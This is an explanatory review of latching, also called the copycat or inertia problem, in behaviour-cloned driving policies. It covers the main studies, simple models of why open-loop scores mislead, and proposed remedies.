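# Latching in imitation-trained autonomous driving: the evidence on repeated steering, braking and failure to accelerate

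## What does it mean for a learned driver to latch?

Latching is a fault of self-driving software that learned to drive by copying recorded drivers. The software repeats its own last action even when the road requires a different one, because in the recordings the last action nearly always predicted the next. A car with this fault may keep braking with nothing in front of it, keep turning after the bend has ended, or stay stopped at a green light because it was already stopped. Researchers have described the fault since 2005, under several names and sometimes with slightly different definitions.

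*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates latching with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver choosing between throttle and brake may respond to the timing of the light, to pedestrians, or to what she was already doing. In recordings of her driving, braking at one moment usually follows braking at the moment before. The previous action alone therefore predicts the current one almost always, and a program trained on the recordings comes to depend on it. If the program then drives the car and brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked. In the recordings, that was followed by more braking, so the program brakes again because of its own earlier braking rather than the light, and the cycle repeats. The example is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it includes both conditions needed for latching, which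 are an input that reveals the past action and a driver whose own mistakes affect that input.

### Copying a driver, and testing the copy

The learned function that turns what the car observes into an action, or into a planned path, is its policy. The human or program whose driving it copies is the expert. Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get from one to the other, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents it as ordinary supervised learning. Someone records the expert and cuts the recordings into $M$ pairs, each holding an observation $s_j$ and the action $a_j$ that the expert took. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs $f(s_j, \theta)$ lie as close as possible, on average, to the expert's actions:

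$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

For steering, the loss $\ell$ can be the squared difference between the two angles. LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a half-metre-long toy truck this way in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005, usually cited under Muller's name). A person wearing video goggles steered the truck around obstacles with a joystick while a computer stored 15 frames a second, each with its steering angle, so two seconds of swerving round a bush yields 30 training pairs.

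Cutting the recording into pairs discards the effect of each action on the next observation. A car that brakes, for example, takes its next picture at a lower speed. The formula treats the thirty pairs as unrelated. Santana points out that the usual assumption of independent pairs ignores the correlation between consecutive actions, and a latching policy exploits that correlation.

The recordings are also off-policy data, which means they show the results of the expert's actions and not of the policy's own. If the expert always stayed in the middle of the lane, no frame shows the view from the kerb together with the steering that would bring the car back. To collect on-policy data, researchers would let the half-trained policy drive and have the expert supply the right action for each situation it reached.

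The same distinction leads to two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the evaluator feeds the policy a recorded frame, such as one from the expert's approach to a junction, compares the policy's output with what the expert did, and moves on to the next recorded frame whatever the output was. LeCun and colleagues, for instance, counted how often the predicted steering fell into the same category as the human's (left, straight or right). In a closed-loop test, the policy's output moves the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so affects the next input. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built such a test in the CARLA simulator, where the car has to reach a goal within a time limit and fails the run at the first collision above a set force. Researchers test many current planners both ways. Tang, Feng and colleagues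 (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, report open-loop results on the nuScenes recordings and closed-loop results on the Bench2Drive simulator.

If the model wrongly brakes at the yellow light, an open-loop test counts one error, and the next frame still comes from a driver who did not brake. In a closed-loop test, the model's later inputs reflect its braking.

(The words have a second use that can mislead. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) applies "open-loop policy" to a policy that outputs a block of 25 actions from one observation, without consulting new observations in between. There the term describes how the policy acts. Here it always describes the test.)

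### How the past action gets into the input

A policy can repeat its last action only if its input indicates what that action was. In the driving studies, this information has come from the car's turning rate, its speed, or a record of its past actions or positions.

The toy truck had no sensor reading for its rate of turn, but the network could have inferred it from how the scenery shifted sideways between two successive camera frames. People steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well. LeCun and colleagues warned that with several frames the robot "would simply turn in circles," so they gave their network images from a single instant.

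Other designers have tried giving the policy a more explicit motion history. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) tried including the previous action among the inputs to a policy that sets acceleration and turn rate ten times a second in simulated highway driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, a system from the self-driving company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) drew the car's past positions as dots on an overhead map. The dots are a fixed time apart, so they get closer together as the car slows down.

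Speed is the least obvious of these signals because it is not an action and needs no memory. The policy of Codevilla and colleagues received one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's current speed. A speed of zero is still strong evidence of what the driver was just doing, and in recordings full of red lights, stopped cars overwhelmingly stay stopped. Recent work tends to group speed with acceleration and turning rate as "ego status". Tang and colleagues describe a planner that relies on ego status as driving "by inertia" instead of by sight.

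Spencer and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect routes. A past action reaches the present decision directly when the designer lists it as an input, as in Kuefler's work, and indirectly when it changes the state of the car, such as its turn rate or speed, which the policy then observes. The indirect routes are hard to block. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, observe that a network can often infer the previous action from the last two frames. Processing the input can also leak this information. In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), lining up overhead views from several moments reveals the car's own recent movement through the apparent shift of irrelevant objects between them.

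A designer cannot simply remove all information about motion and past actions from a policy's inputs. A single image does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Codevilla and colleagues note that a policy that isn't given its own speed cannot learn whether reaching a desired speed calls for throttle or brake. Spencer and colleagues add that smooth control often requires some dependence on past actions.

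A policy latches when its output follows its past action and barely responds to changes in the scene. Repetition alone does not show latching, because careful drivers also brake for seconds on end. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested what a policy responds to by swapping its inputs between recorded frames. The policy was trained by behaviour cloning to fly a quadrotor through simulated forests, with its last velocity command among the inputs. Its median error was 0.02 metres per second in the open-loop test, but it completed none of 60 missions in closed loop. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead, which is the clearest evidence that one signal can stand in for another.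 These results come from one simulated aircraft, with a single training run per recipe, and the numbers do not carry over to cars, but the swap is still a good way to make the definition precise.

### Latching, copycat, inertia, causal confusion

Spencer and colleagues use "latching" to describe a robot that, having begun to brake, continues to brake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, define it as "a naive repetition of past actions." Their minimal example uses five levers instead of a vehicle. The expert knows which lever is correct and pulls it nearly every time, so a pull in the recordings is strong evidence of which lever is correct. The learner isn't given this information, so its first pull is a guess. In the bad cases, it then treats the guess as if the expert had made it and pulls the same lever for 2,000 steps,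 despite all the feedback, so it is right in about one episode out of five. Latching can therefore occur without momentum or smooth steering, because the expert's actions carried information that the learner's own actions lack.

Wen and colleagues coined the term "copycat problem" in 2020 for imitators that predict the expert's previous action, typically inferred from a sequence of observations, instead of the next one. Swamy and colleagues treat "copycat problem", "latching" and "self-delusion", a term from work on sequence models, as names for the same problem. The difference between the first two is mostly that "copycat" emphasizes what the policy learned from the data rather than what the car then does.

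Codevilla and colleagues used the narrower term "inertia problem" for a false association between low speed and no acceleration, which makes a car stop too much and restart with difficulty. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a special case of the copycat problem. That describes the outcome fairly, since a car that keeps repeating "no throttle" stays stopped at a traffic light. It describes the mechanism less well, because Codevilla's policy had only a speed reading that correlates with the previous action, not a sequence of frames from which to recover it.

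"Causal confusion" is the broadest of the four terms. It comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which also calls it causal misidentification, and it means that a cloned policy fails because it mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In the paper's example, a car's camera view includes a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes, and a policy trained on those images learns to brake when the lamp is on. This is also latching, because the lamp shows the car's own last action, and Wen and colleagues point out that de Haan's experiments all add the previous action to the input in some way. But the definition also covers a policy that brakes for a roadside object that merely tended to stand near the recorded stops, even if it doesn't repeat its previous action. The word "causal" is disputed, since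 Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs met in training and those met in use.

Most current papers keep this order. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, calls the copying of past actions the copycat problem and, more generally, causal confusion. Others use the terms more loosely, such as Wen and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" had all served as names for one issue. Tang and colleagues and the vehicle-following paper both trace causal confusion to the toy truck, although LeCun and colleagues never used the phrase and wrote fourteen years before de Haan's paper.

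The meaning of "inertia" has changed the most. *CausalVAD* (2026) uses "inertia bias" for the tendency to expect other vehicles to go straight because the lanes are straight, which doesn't involve the car's own past actions. *MOON* (2026) uses "inertia" for navigation policies that fail to change course after going astray. Most of that harm remained when the experimenters replaced the stored images with copies of the current one or with noise, so copying the past can hardly explain it.

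Neither the name nor the symptom reliably identifies latching. Policies that receive history often fit the recordings better but drive worse, and many authors interpret that pattern as latching. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* reproduces the pattern but leaves open the possibility that more inputs simply give a policy more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

### The studies usually cited

Spencer et al. grouped the driving literature by the action that repeats. Muller et al., with the toy truck, first noted the effect in steering. Kuefler et al., Bansal et al. and de Haan et al. noted it in braking, and Codevilla et al. noted a correlation between speed and desired acceleration. A year later, Swamy et al., whose paper shares two authors with Spencer et al.'s, gave nearly the same list but left de Haan et al. out of the braking group.

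The grouping is useful, but "noted" covers predictions, hypothetical examples and observed behavior. The truck that turns in circles is a prediction made to justify a design choice. Kuefler and colleagues wrote about over-reliance on previous actions in general, which for their policies meant both acceleration and turn rate, and did not single out braking. Bansal and colleagues support their concern about past motion by describing what a network *may* learn to do at a stop sign. De Haan's dashboard lamp is hypothetical, but the same paper reports experiments on games and simulated control tasks and reprints another group's driving results. Codevilla and colleagues base their description of the inertia problem on closed-loop driving in a simulator.

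## Why does repeating the last action look right on recordings and fail on the road?

Suppose a driver repeatedly cruises for 20 seconds and then brakes for 4 seconds behind a slower car. The car records the driver's action, either "cruise" or "brake", ten times a second, so each cycle has 240 steps. The driver changes action at two of them, to start braking and to stop braking. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at those two steps, so its open-loop score is 99.2%.

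The same policy cannot drive. In the open-loop test, the driver's real action replaces every mistake a tenth of a second later. In closed loop, nothing corrects the mistakes, so the policy hits the slower car if it starts out cruising, and stops and never moves again if it starts out braking. Wen and colleagues made the same point in 2021 using a recording of a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the last action makes only one error on that recording, when the light turns green, but it never moves when it has to drive.

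### Why training settles for copying

A policy that learned the driver's real reason for braking could score 100%, so it is not obvious why training would stop at 99.2%. The 2021 paper offers a rough condition. Training prefers copying when

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

where $\theta^{R*}$ stands for the best-driving policy that the network could represent, the left side is that policy's mean squared error on the recordings, and $\epsilon_{CP}$ is the fraction of frames that are changepoints, with copying counted as an error of 1 at each.

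In the invented drive, $\epsilon_{CP}$ is 2/240, or 0.83%. Suppose another policy responds to the road and brakes three-tenths of a second earlier than the driver did. That isn't bad driving, but it differs from the recording at three steps per cycle (1.25%), so the policy fits the recording worse than the copier does. Recording at 30 frames a second widens the gap, because the copier's error rate falls to 2 in 720, or 0.28%, while the early-braking policy's stays at 1.25%.

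Wen and colleagues say that the argument isn't fully rigorous, because some other policy might drive well and fit the recordings better than copying does. For example, a policy could copy the last action by default and stop copying when the car ahead slows down. In practice, training probably produces some mixture of copying and responding to the road.

### A rare mistake that lasts

Suppose a policy mostly responds to the road, but at each step on a clear road it has a small chance $e$ of braking for no reason. Once it is braking on a clear road, it has a chance $r$ per step of releasing the brake. This is a two-state Markov chain, which Ulm University's *Markov chains* introduces with a phone that is either free or busy. Let $b$ be the share of clear-road time that the policy spends braking. Over a long drive false stops must begin as often as they end, so

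$$(1-b)\,e = b\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.001$, the policy brakes falsely about once every 100 seconds of clear driving. If $r = 0.9$, it releases the brake almost immediately. If $r = 0.01$, as one might expect of a policy that relies heavily on its last action, the average false stop lasts 100 steps, or 10 seconds.

| Policy | $e$ | $r$ | Average false stop | Clear-road time spent braking | Open-loop score |
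|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.11 s | 0.11% | 99.88% |
| Slow release | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 s | 9.1% | 99.50% |

The open-loop scores are calculated on the assumption that both policies brake correctly whenever the recorded driver does. At 199 of the 240 steps, the driver was already cruising, and both policies have the same small chance of error. They differ only at the single step where the driver releases the brake, which the quick-release policy gets right 90% of the time and the slow-release policy 1% of the time. Averaged over 240 steps, this makes a difference of 0.37 percentage points in their open-loop scores. On the road, the slow-release policy spends about 80 times as much of its time braking unnecessarily as the quick-release policy does.

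The share $b$ depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $r$, so braking falsely a tenth as often helps exactly as much as releasing ten times as readily. But each recorded cycle gives 199 chances to catch a false start of braking and one chance to catch a failure to release. Anyone who tunes a policy by its average open-loop error will mostly be working on $e$. (The pure copier is the limiting case $r = 0$. However rare its false braking, the first instance is also the last.)

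The model is crude because it holds both chances constant. A real car that has stopped in the wrong place also faces an unfamiliar view, which could make it recover even more slowly. Theorists have derived formal bounds on how such errors accumulate, and the dispute over the cause of latching depends partly on those bounds.

### How badly do real scores mislead?

Codevilla and others trained a range of urban driving models in simulation for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) and compared each model's prediction error with how well it drove. A network with very low prediction error could be catastrophically bad at driving, while some networks with fairly high error drove well. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the comparison covered 45 models, and the correlation between mean squared error and success rate was only 0.39. Mean absolute error and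 two other measures correlated more strongly with success rate, at above 0.6.

Distance from the recorded path is still a poor guide to how well newer planners drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven of them and compared each planner's average distance from the recorded path with its closed-loop driving score. If smaller distances reliably went with better driving, the rank correlation would be near −1. It was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from chance with seven planners. The planner that stayed closest to the recorded paths had the second-worst driving score. A different open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It checks whether a planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. So the problem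 is partly what people choose to measure on the recordings, though eight planners is a small sample.

A planner can fail in closed loop for many reasons besides copying, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect. Lee's quadrotor experiment comes closer, because input swaps had already shown that the policy copied. On recorded expert flights, it chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98% of frames. Lee then had the expert label situations that a retrained version of the policy had reached by flying. In those, the original policy matched the expert in only 57% of frames, and its median velocity error was 0.50 metres per second, compared with 0.02 on the recordings.

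### Leaving the past action out

Withholding the last action may not help, because the policy can often infer it from successive positions or images. For example, three positions recorded half a second apart are enough to show that a car covered 5 metres and then 4, so it slowed from 10 to 8 metres per second and was braking. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that has a history of images and meets a pedestrian. The expert brakes at once, but a policy that repeats its last action brakes late or never. Training and validation error are both low in such cases, so the usual check for overfitting does not reveal the problem.

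Some information about the past is useful, which makes it hard to say what exactly should go. Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, give a precise answer. Write $A^I_t$ for the imitator's action at time $t$ and $A^E_t$ for the expert's. A policy is free of harmful leakage if

$$A^I_t \perp\!\!\!\perp A^E_{t-1} \mid A^E_t$$

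Once we know what the expert is doing now, the expert's previous action should not help us predict what the imitator does. With the slow-release policy, this leak is about as large as it can be. At the steps of the invented drive where the driver is cruising, the policy also cruises 99.9% of the time if the driver was cruising just before, but only 1% of the time if the driver was braking just before.

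Seo and colleagues measured the leak for cloned policies in four simulated movement tasks and found that leakier policies scored lower. However, they varied the policies by changing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and more data also improves a policy in other ways.

Withholding more inputs also causes problems. When Lee removed both the last command and the measured velocity from the inputs of a policy retrained with expert corrections, the policy stopped copying either directly. But it fit the recordings much worse, with a median error of 0.31 metres per second. The last command also still influenced its output through a separate network that forecast the next observation and had kept the command as an input.

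### A test for copying, and a way to suppress it

The best-known direct test of this account is the 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues. They proposed that copying arises when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. Their opening example is a car at a traffic light, but their main experiments used six standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, none of which involved driving. In five (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d), a simulated body has to walk, run or hop, and in Reacher it has to reach a target.

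In the second condition, the observations contained only joint positions, with velocities and external forces removed. The cloned policy received the last two observations, which were enough to infer motion. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning with access to the full state.

To test whether the clone was copying its own past actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network on each task to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone, once for the expert and once for the clone. The clone's actions should be about as predictable as the expert's if it imitated the expert, and more predictable if it copied itself. They were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. The second column of the table of their results gives the prediction error for the expert divided by the error for the clone, and the remaining columns give the average reward per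 episode.

| Task | Expert error ÷ clone error | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Clone with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

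Across the six tasks, clones with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One Walker2d clone kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move from rest, much like the car at the green light.

A second measurement shows that the clones had recovered the past action. In Hopper, the experimenters trained a network to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features and the current action. The mean squared error was 0.38 thousandths, compared with 5.00 thousandths when the network had only the current action. The clone had computed its past actions from joint positions, since it was never given them directly.

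The remedy attacks those features. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns the features into an action. A third network $D$, the adversary, tries to predict the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t), a_t\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t}, a_t), a_{t-1}\big)$$

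The first term is the ordinary imitation error. The second is an "information bottleneck", which adds noise to the features and penalizes every bit of information they carry, whatever it is about. The third is the adversary's error, which the encoder is trained to increase and the adversary is trained to decrease. Here $\mu_{e_t}$ denotes the features before the noise is added.

The adversary also receives the current action $a_t$, which is important because the previous and current actions agree at 238 of the 240 steps in the invented drive. Removing all information about the previous action would therefore leave the policy with almost none about the current one. Given the current action, the adversary can predict the previous one at those 238 steps without using the features. The features can improve its prediction only at the two steps where the action changes, so training pushes the encoder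 to remove information about the previous action at those steps.

The remedy raised reward in all six tasks and more than doubled it in Walker2d and Hopper. It also raised open-loop error, the error on held-out recordings, in all six. In Walker2d, reward rose from 592 to 1296 while error rose from 0.0136 to 0.0229. Picking the policy with the lower open-loop error would have meant picking the worse one in every task. In Hopper, a version of the remedy without the bottleneck left the features with no usable information about the previous action beyond what can be inferred from the current action.

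In the paper's own tasks, a second observation helped in five cases out of six, and the drop in the sixth, Humanoid, is well within the variation between training runs. The results are therefore weak support for the paradox that researchers often cite the paper for, that a longer history makes a clone worse. Humanoid also has by far the strongest sign of copying, yet the remedy left the clone at about a seventh of the expert's reward. The clone's actions were still around five times as predictable as the expert's, so much of the copying may have survived, or something else may have limited its performance. In HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from simpler features in general.

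Conference reviewers of the paper by Wen and colleagues raised further doubts. One pointed out that a cloned policy tends to average out noise in the expert's actions, which would make its own actions more predictable even if it didn't copy the previous action. That reviewer accepted the authors' reply, but averaging could still explain part of the gap. Others noted that the experts were unusually clean, that the experimenters had hidden the velocities artificially, and that the gain looked insignificant in a trial with images. In the paper, Wen and colleagues concede the point about images, which matters for driving because images are the usual input.

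Later work has complicated the diagnosis, since a policy can evidently copy more than the expert without much harm, and receiving a history can harm a policy even when it doesn't copy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a one-step version of the predictability test to simulated robot arms. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert, as in 2020. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, were far less predictable than the expert. Yet the diffusion policies' success clearly dropped when they received a history, while the regression policies had no such drop.

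The remedy also did less well when Seo and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, retested it on four of the original tasks with different recordings. It clearly beat plain cloning in Walker2d but gave no consistent gain on the others, and in one Hopper setting the score fell from 47.7 to 36.9 out of 100. Their comparison included one driving task, following a lane in the CARLA simulator from camera images. The remedy scored 57.1 on it and plain cloning scored 52.5, a difference smaller than plain cloning's standard error of 6.2.

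## What is the evidence that steering repeats itself?

The claim that a cloned policy will repeat its own steering dates to 2005 work by LeCun and colleagues on a toy truck. They recorded a person driving it on 17 days in the winter of 2003–04, in parks, yards and cluttered construction areas. The 1,500 clips averaged 85 frames, or just under six seconds, and yielded about 127,000 pairs of images from the truck's two forward-facing cameras. They trained a small neural network on 95,000 pairs and tested it on the other 32,000, which came from different clips. The network had to predict the person's steering at each moment from a single left-and-right pair.

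On the test pairs, the truck's steering fell into a different category (left, straight or right) from the person's 35.8% of the time. LeCun and colleagues argued that the truck drove better than this suggests, because it can often pass a bush on either side, and starting a turn half a second before the person did counts as seven or eight errors. They published videos of the truck driving itself, but no count of runs or crashes. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), two of whom had helped to build the truck, wrote in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that it drove tens of metres across a construction site littered with debris but could not go far without crashing. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) gives its average distance between crashes in complex surroundings as about 20 metres.

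### Why the truck saw only one moment

LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that several successive frames would have helped the network pick out nearby obstacles. They used input from only a single moment because steering is smooth and successive frames reveal the rate of turn. Given those frames, the network would have output that rate whatever was in front of the truck, and the truck would have turned in circles.

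The first step is well supported. The truck's driver had to go straight until an obstacle was close, then steer round it, and otherwise avoid turning, so the recordings were bound to contain long steady stretches. *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) concluded that, on ordinary roads, a network could predict steering and speed 0.3 seconds ahead quite well from the driver's past manoeuvres alone.

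The rate of turn predicts steering well, but it is less certain that the network would use nothing else. The truck's results make this plausible. If the person changed steering category twice in each clip, a network that repeated the previous frame's category would be wrong on 2 frames in 85, or 2.4%, compared with 35.8% for the network that looked at obstacles. Even a rough estimate of the rate of turn would have fitted the recordings far better than the real system did.

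The claim that the truck would drive in circles is the least certain one. A truck that copies its own steering perfectly and sets off straight will keep going straight until it hits something, and will circle only if a bump or a stray output starts a turn. LeCun and colleagues never reported building the multi-frame network, so nobody knows whether it would have driven straight or in circles.

### Networks that used the past anyway

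Twelve years later, other groups gave steering networks exactly the kind of input that LeCun and colleagues had avoided, and reported large gains. Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, used 7.26 hours of highway and city driving released by the driver-assistance company comma.ai. Their network had a memory covering the last five seconds of images. Its typical error was 14.93 degrees of steering-wheel angle, compared with 17.44 for the matching network without memory, a reduction of 14%. (The 35% improvement in their abstract is relative to an older and simpler network, which had an error of 23.30 degrees.)

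They also counted steadier steering as a success. Their measure of how abruptly the predicted angle changes fell from 43.9 to 8.2 when they added memory. But a network that only repeated its last output would also do extremely well on this measure, and they gave no value for the human driver, so the result doesn't show whether the network had become as smooth as a person or too smooth.

Chi and Mu trained on about 405,000 frames recorded by the online-education company Udacity and tested on a separate recording of just under five minutes. Their network took 15 frames at a time and fed its previous predictions of speed, steering torque and wheel angle back into the next prediction. Its error was 0.0637, compared with 0.0948 for the best single-frame network they tried and 0.2077 for always predicting straight ahead. Without the feedback, the error rose to 0.0729.

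Neither group reported letting its network drive. Chi and Mu objected to judging a steering network by how often a human has to take over, because that measure treats errors of 1 degree and 20 degrees alike. Their results match what LeCun and colleagues would have predicted for a network that copies, but one would also expect them if the past is simply useful for steering. An open-loop test can't distinguish between these explanations.

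PilotNet, the truck's successor at the chip company NVIDIA, steers from one camera image at a time, and by 2020 it averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, according to Bojarski and colleagues. So keeping to a lane doesn't require a memory, though this result doesn't show that a memory would have done harm. However, *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula SAE Racecar* (2017) reports that working frame by frame did not produce smooth steering in a basic simulation, although the particular networks may have been at fault.

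### Bad steering with nothing to copy

A model can predict well on recordings and still steer badly for reasons other than latching. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* describes two models with similar prediction errors on recordings. One drove successfully and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. One large error in a bend can cause a crash but be too brief to change the average error much.

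Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined some other causes with one-tenth-scale model cars on a 17-metre track. They trained steering networks on either slow laps of about 24 seconds or fast laps of about 15, then had each network drive ten laps at both speeds. The networks took either one frame or three as input. In the table, "error" is the average difference from the recorded steering.

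| Network | Trained on | Error, same speed | Collisions, same speed | Error, other speed | Collisions, other speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | Slow laps | 0.0232 | 0 | 0.0473 | 10 |
| One frame | Fast laps | 0.0237 | 2 | 0.0266 | 16 |
| Three frames | Slow laps | 0.0888 | 0 | 0.1298 | 20 |
| Three frames | Fast laps | 0.0612 | 8 | 0.0614 | 19 |

In the second row, a network trained on fast laps predicted the steering on slow laps almost as well, yet it hit the walls 16 times when it had to drive slowly. It turned in too early because it had learned the timing of a fast driver, who has to begin a turn sooner. Networks trained on slow laps turned too late when they drove fast, and ran into the outside wall. A latching policy would also turn late into a bend, but half of these networks received only one frame, so they had no past to repeat.

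Delay caused similar problems. The one-frame network normally took 24 milliseconds to turn an image into a steering command, and at that delay it could lap the track in 8.5 seconds, about as fast as the human it had learned from. When the experimenters increased the delay to 74 milliseconds, its best safe lap time rose to 10.1 seconds. With the same 74-millisecond delay, a network trained to predict the steering that the human applied 100 milliseconds after each image lapped in 8.5 seconds. Delay doesn't affect an open-loop score, because a recording doesn't change while the network computes.

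The same problem could also have affected the 2005 truck. Its network took about 60 milliseconds to process each image pair. The whole system made ten decisions a second and the truck typically drove at 2 metres per second, so it travelled 20 centimetres between decisions. If LeCun and colleagues had built a multi-frame version and it had steered badly, the extra computing time would have been one possible reason.

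Tampuu and colleagues could not separate the effect of delay from that of decision frequency, because their car processed one image at a time, so every added delay also meant fewer decisions. More recent work suggests that frequency matters less for current planners. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the proposed system left its route 4.3 times per kilometre in simulation, compared with 25.0 for a baseline that acted on older decisions. But the new system beat the baseline's driving score even when it ran at the baseline's rate of ten updates a second, so that improvement came from its added action network rather than from fresher commands.

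*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether replanning more often helps planners complete turns. Four leading planners handled 86–95% of turns on the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores each plan separately, but completed only 9–68% of 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators in closed loop. Letting one planner replan at every simulation step rescued 3 of 12 failed turns, but an irrelevant change, such as moving the starting point by 5 centimetres, rescued 4 of 12. Neither change rescued any of a second planner's nine failed turns.

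Some of these failures look very much like latching but have a different cause. The planner WA-JEPA often drives straight on where it should turn. It could easily have learned to copy the car's past motion, which already reveals the turn in 78% of the turns in its training data, but it inferred turns from the images instead. When Gao and colleagues gave it recorded turns with the navigation command set to "straight", it still planned the turn in 279 of 300 cases, including cases where the past motion gave no hint. In closed loop, it went straight on at junctions where the road also continued straight.

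Another planner, DrivoR, does depend on its own motion, but it does not repeat its steering. It obeys a turn command mainly at low speed, presumably because the recorded drivers slowed down before turning. Feeding it a false speed of 2 metres per second made it take 63 of the 110 turns it had missed.

Many of the other failures began inside the junction with a heading error of a few degrees, which the planner corrected too little. Rotating each plan in the correct direction, typically by a degree or two at most, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating it by the same amount in a random direction rescued 3. A policy that relied heavily on its last action would correct too little, but so would many other policies, and Gao and colleagues did not establish the cause.

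### One frame against several, with the car moving

To settle the 2005 argument, researchers would need to train the same steering network on the same recordings, once with a single input frame and once with several, then let both versions drive and check whether the multi-frame one repeats its own previous steering. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done all of this, although several come close.

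Tampuu and colleagues compared one-frame and three-frame networks that controlled only the steering, in closed loop. On fast laps, the three-frame network had 8 collisions and the one-frame network had 2. But the three-frame network also fitted the recordings worse, whereas a network that copies earlier steering should fit them better, and it had a different internal design. The expert in the recordings was itself a one-frame network, chosen because it steered more evenly than a person with a gamepad. A one-frame learner could in principle match that expert exactly, so this was about the least likely setting for copying to help.

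*Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (Zadok, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the effect of the past action itself. Its steering network for a student racing car at first received the previous steering angle, along with speed, throttle and brake. When all four were removed, the simulated car stayed on the track for six minutes instead of five. This gain is small, comes from a single sequence of changes, and can't be attributed to the steering angle in particular. The next change was to add images from a camera shifted sideways, with the steering corrected to match, which kept the car on the track for three hours.

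*DeepRacing* (2020) tested PilotNet and a network with memory in closed loop in a Formula One game. The two networks differ in much more than memory, and the one with memory predicted steering less accurately on recorded driving, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying either.

The best evidence from real streets comes from the London company Wayve. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained policies to control steering and speed on about 30 hours of city driving. One version received single images from three cameras. Another also received optical flow, a map of how each part of the front view had moved since the previous frame. Adding optical flow reduced the open-loop error from 0.0744 to 0.0633, but it also reduced the distance between human interventions from 306 metres to 253.

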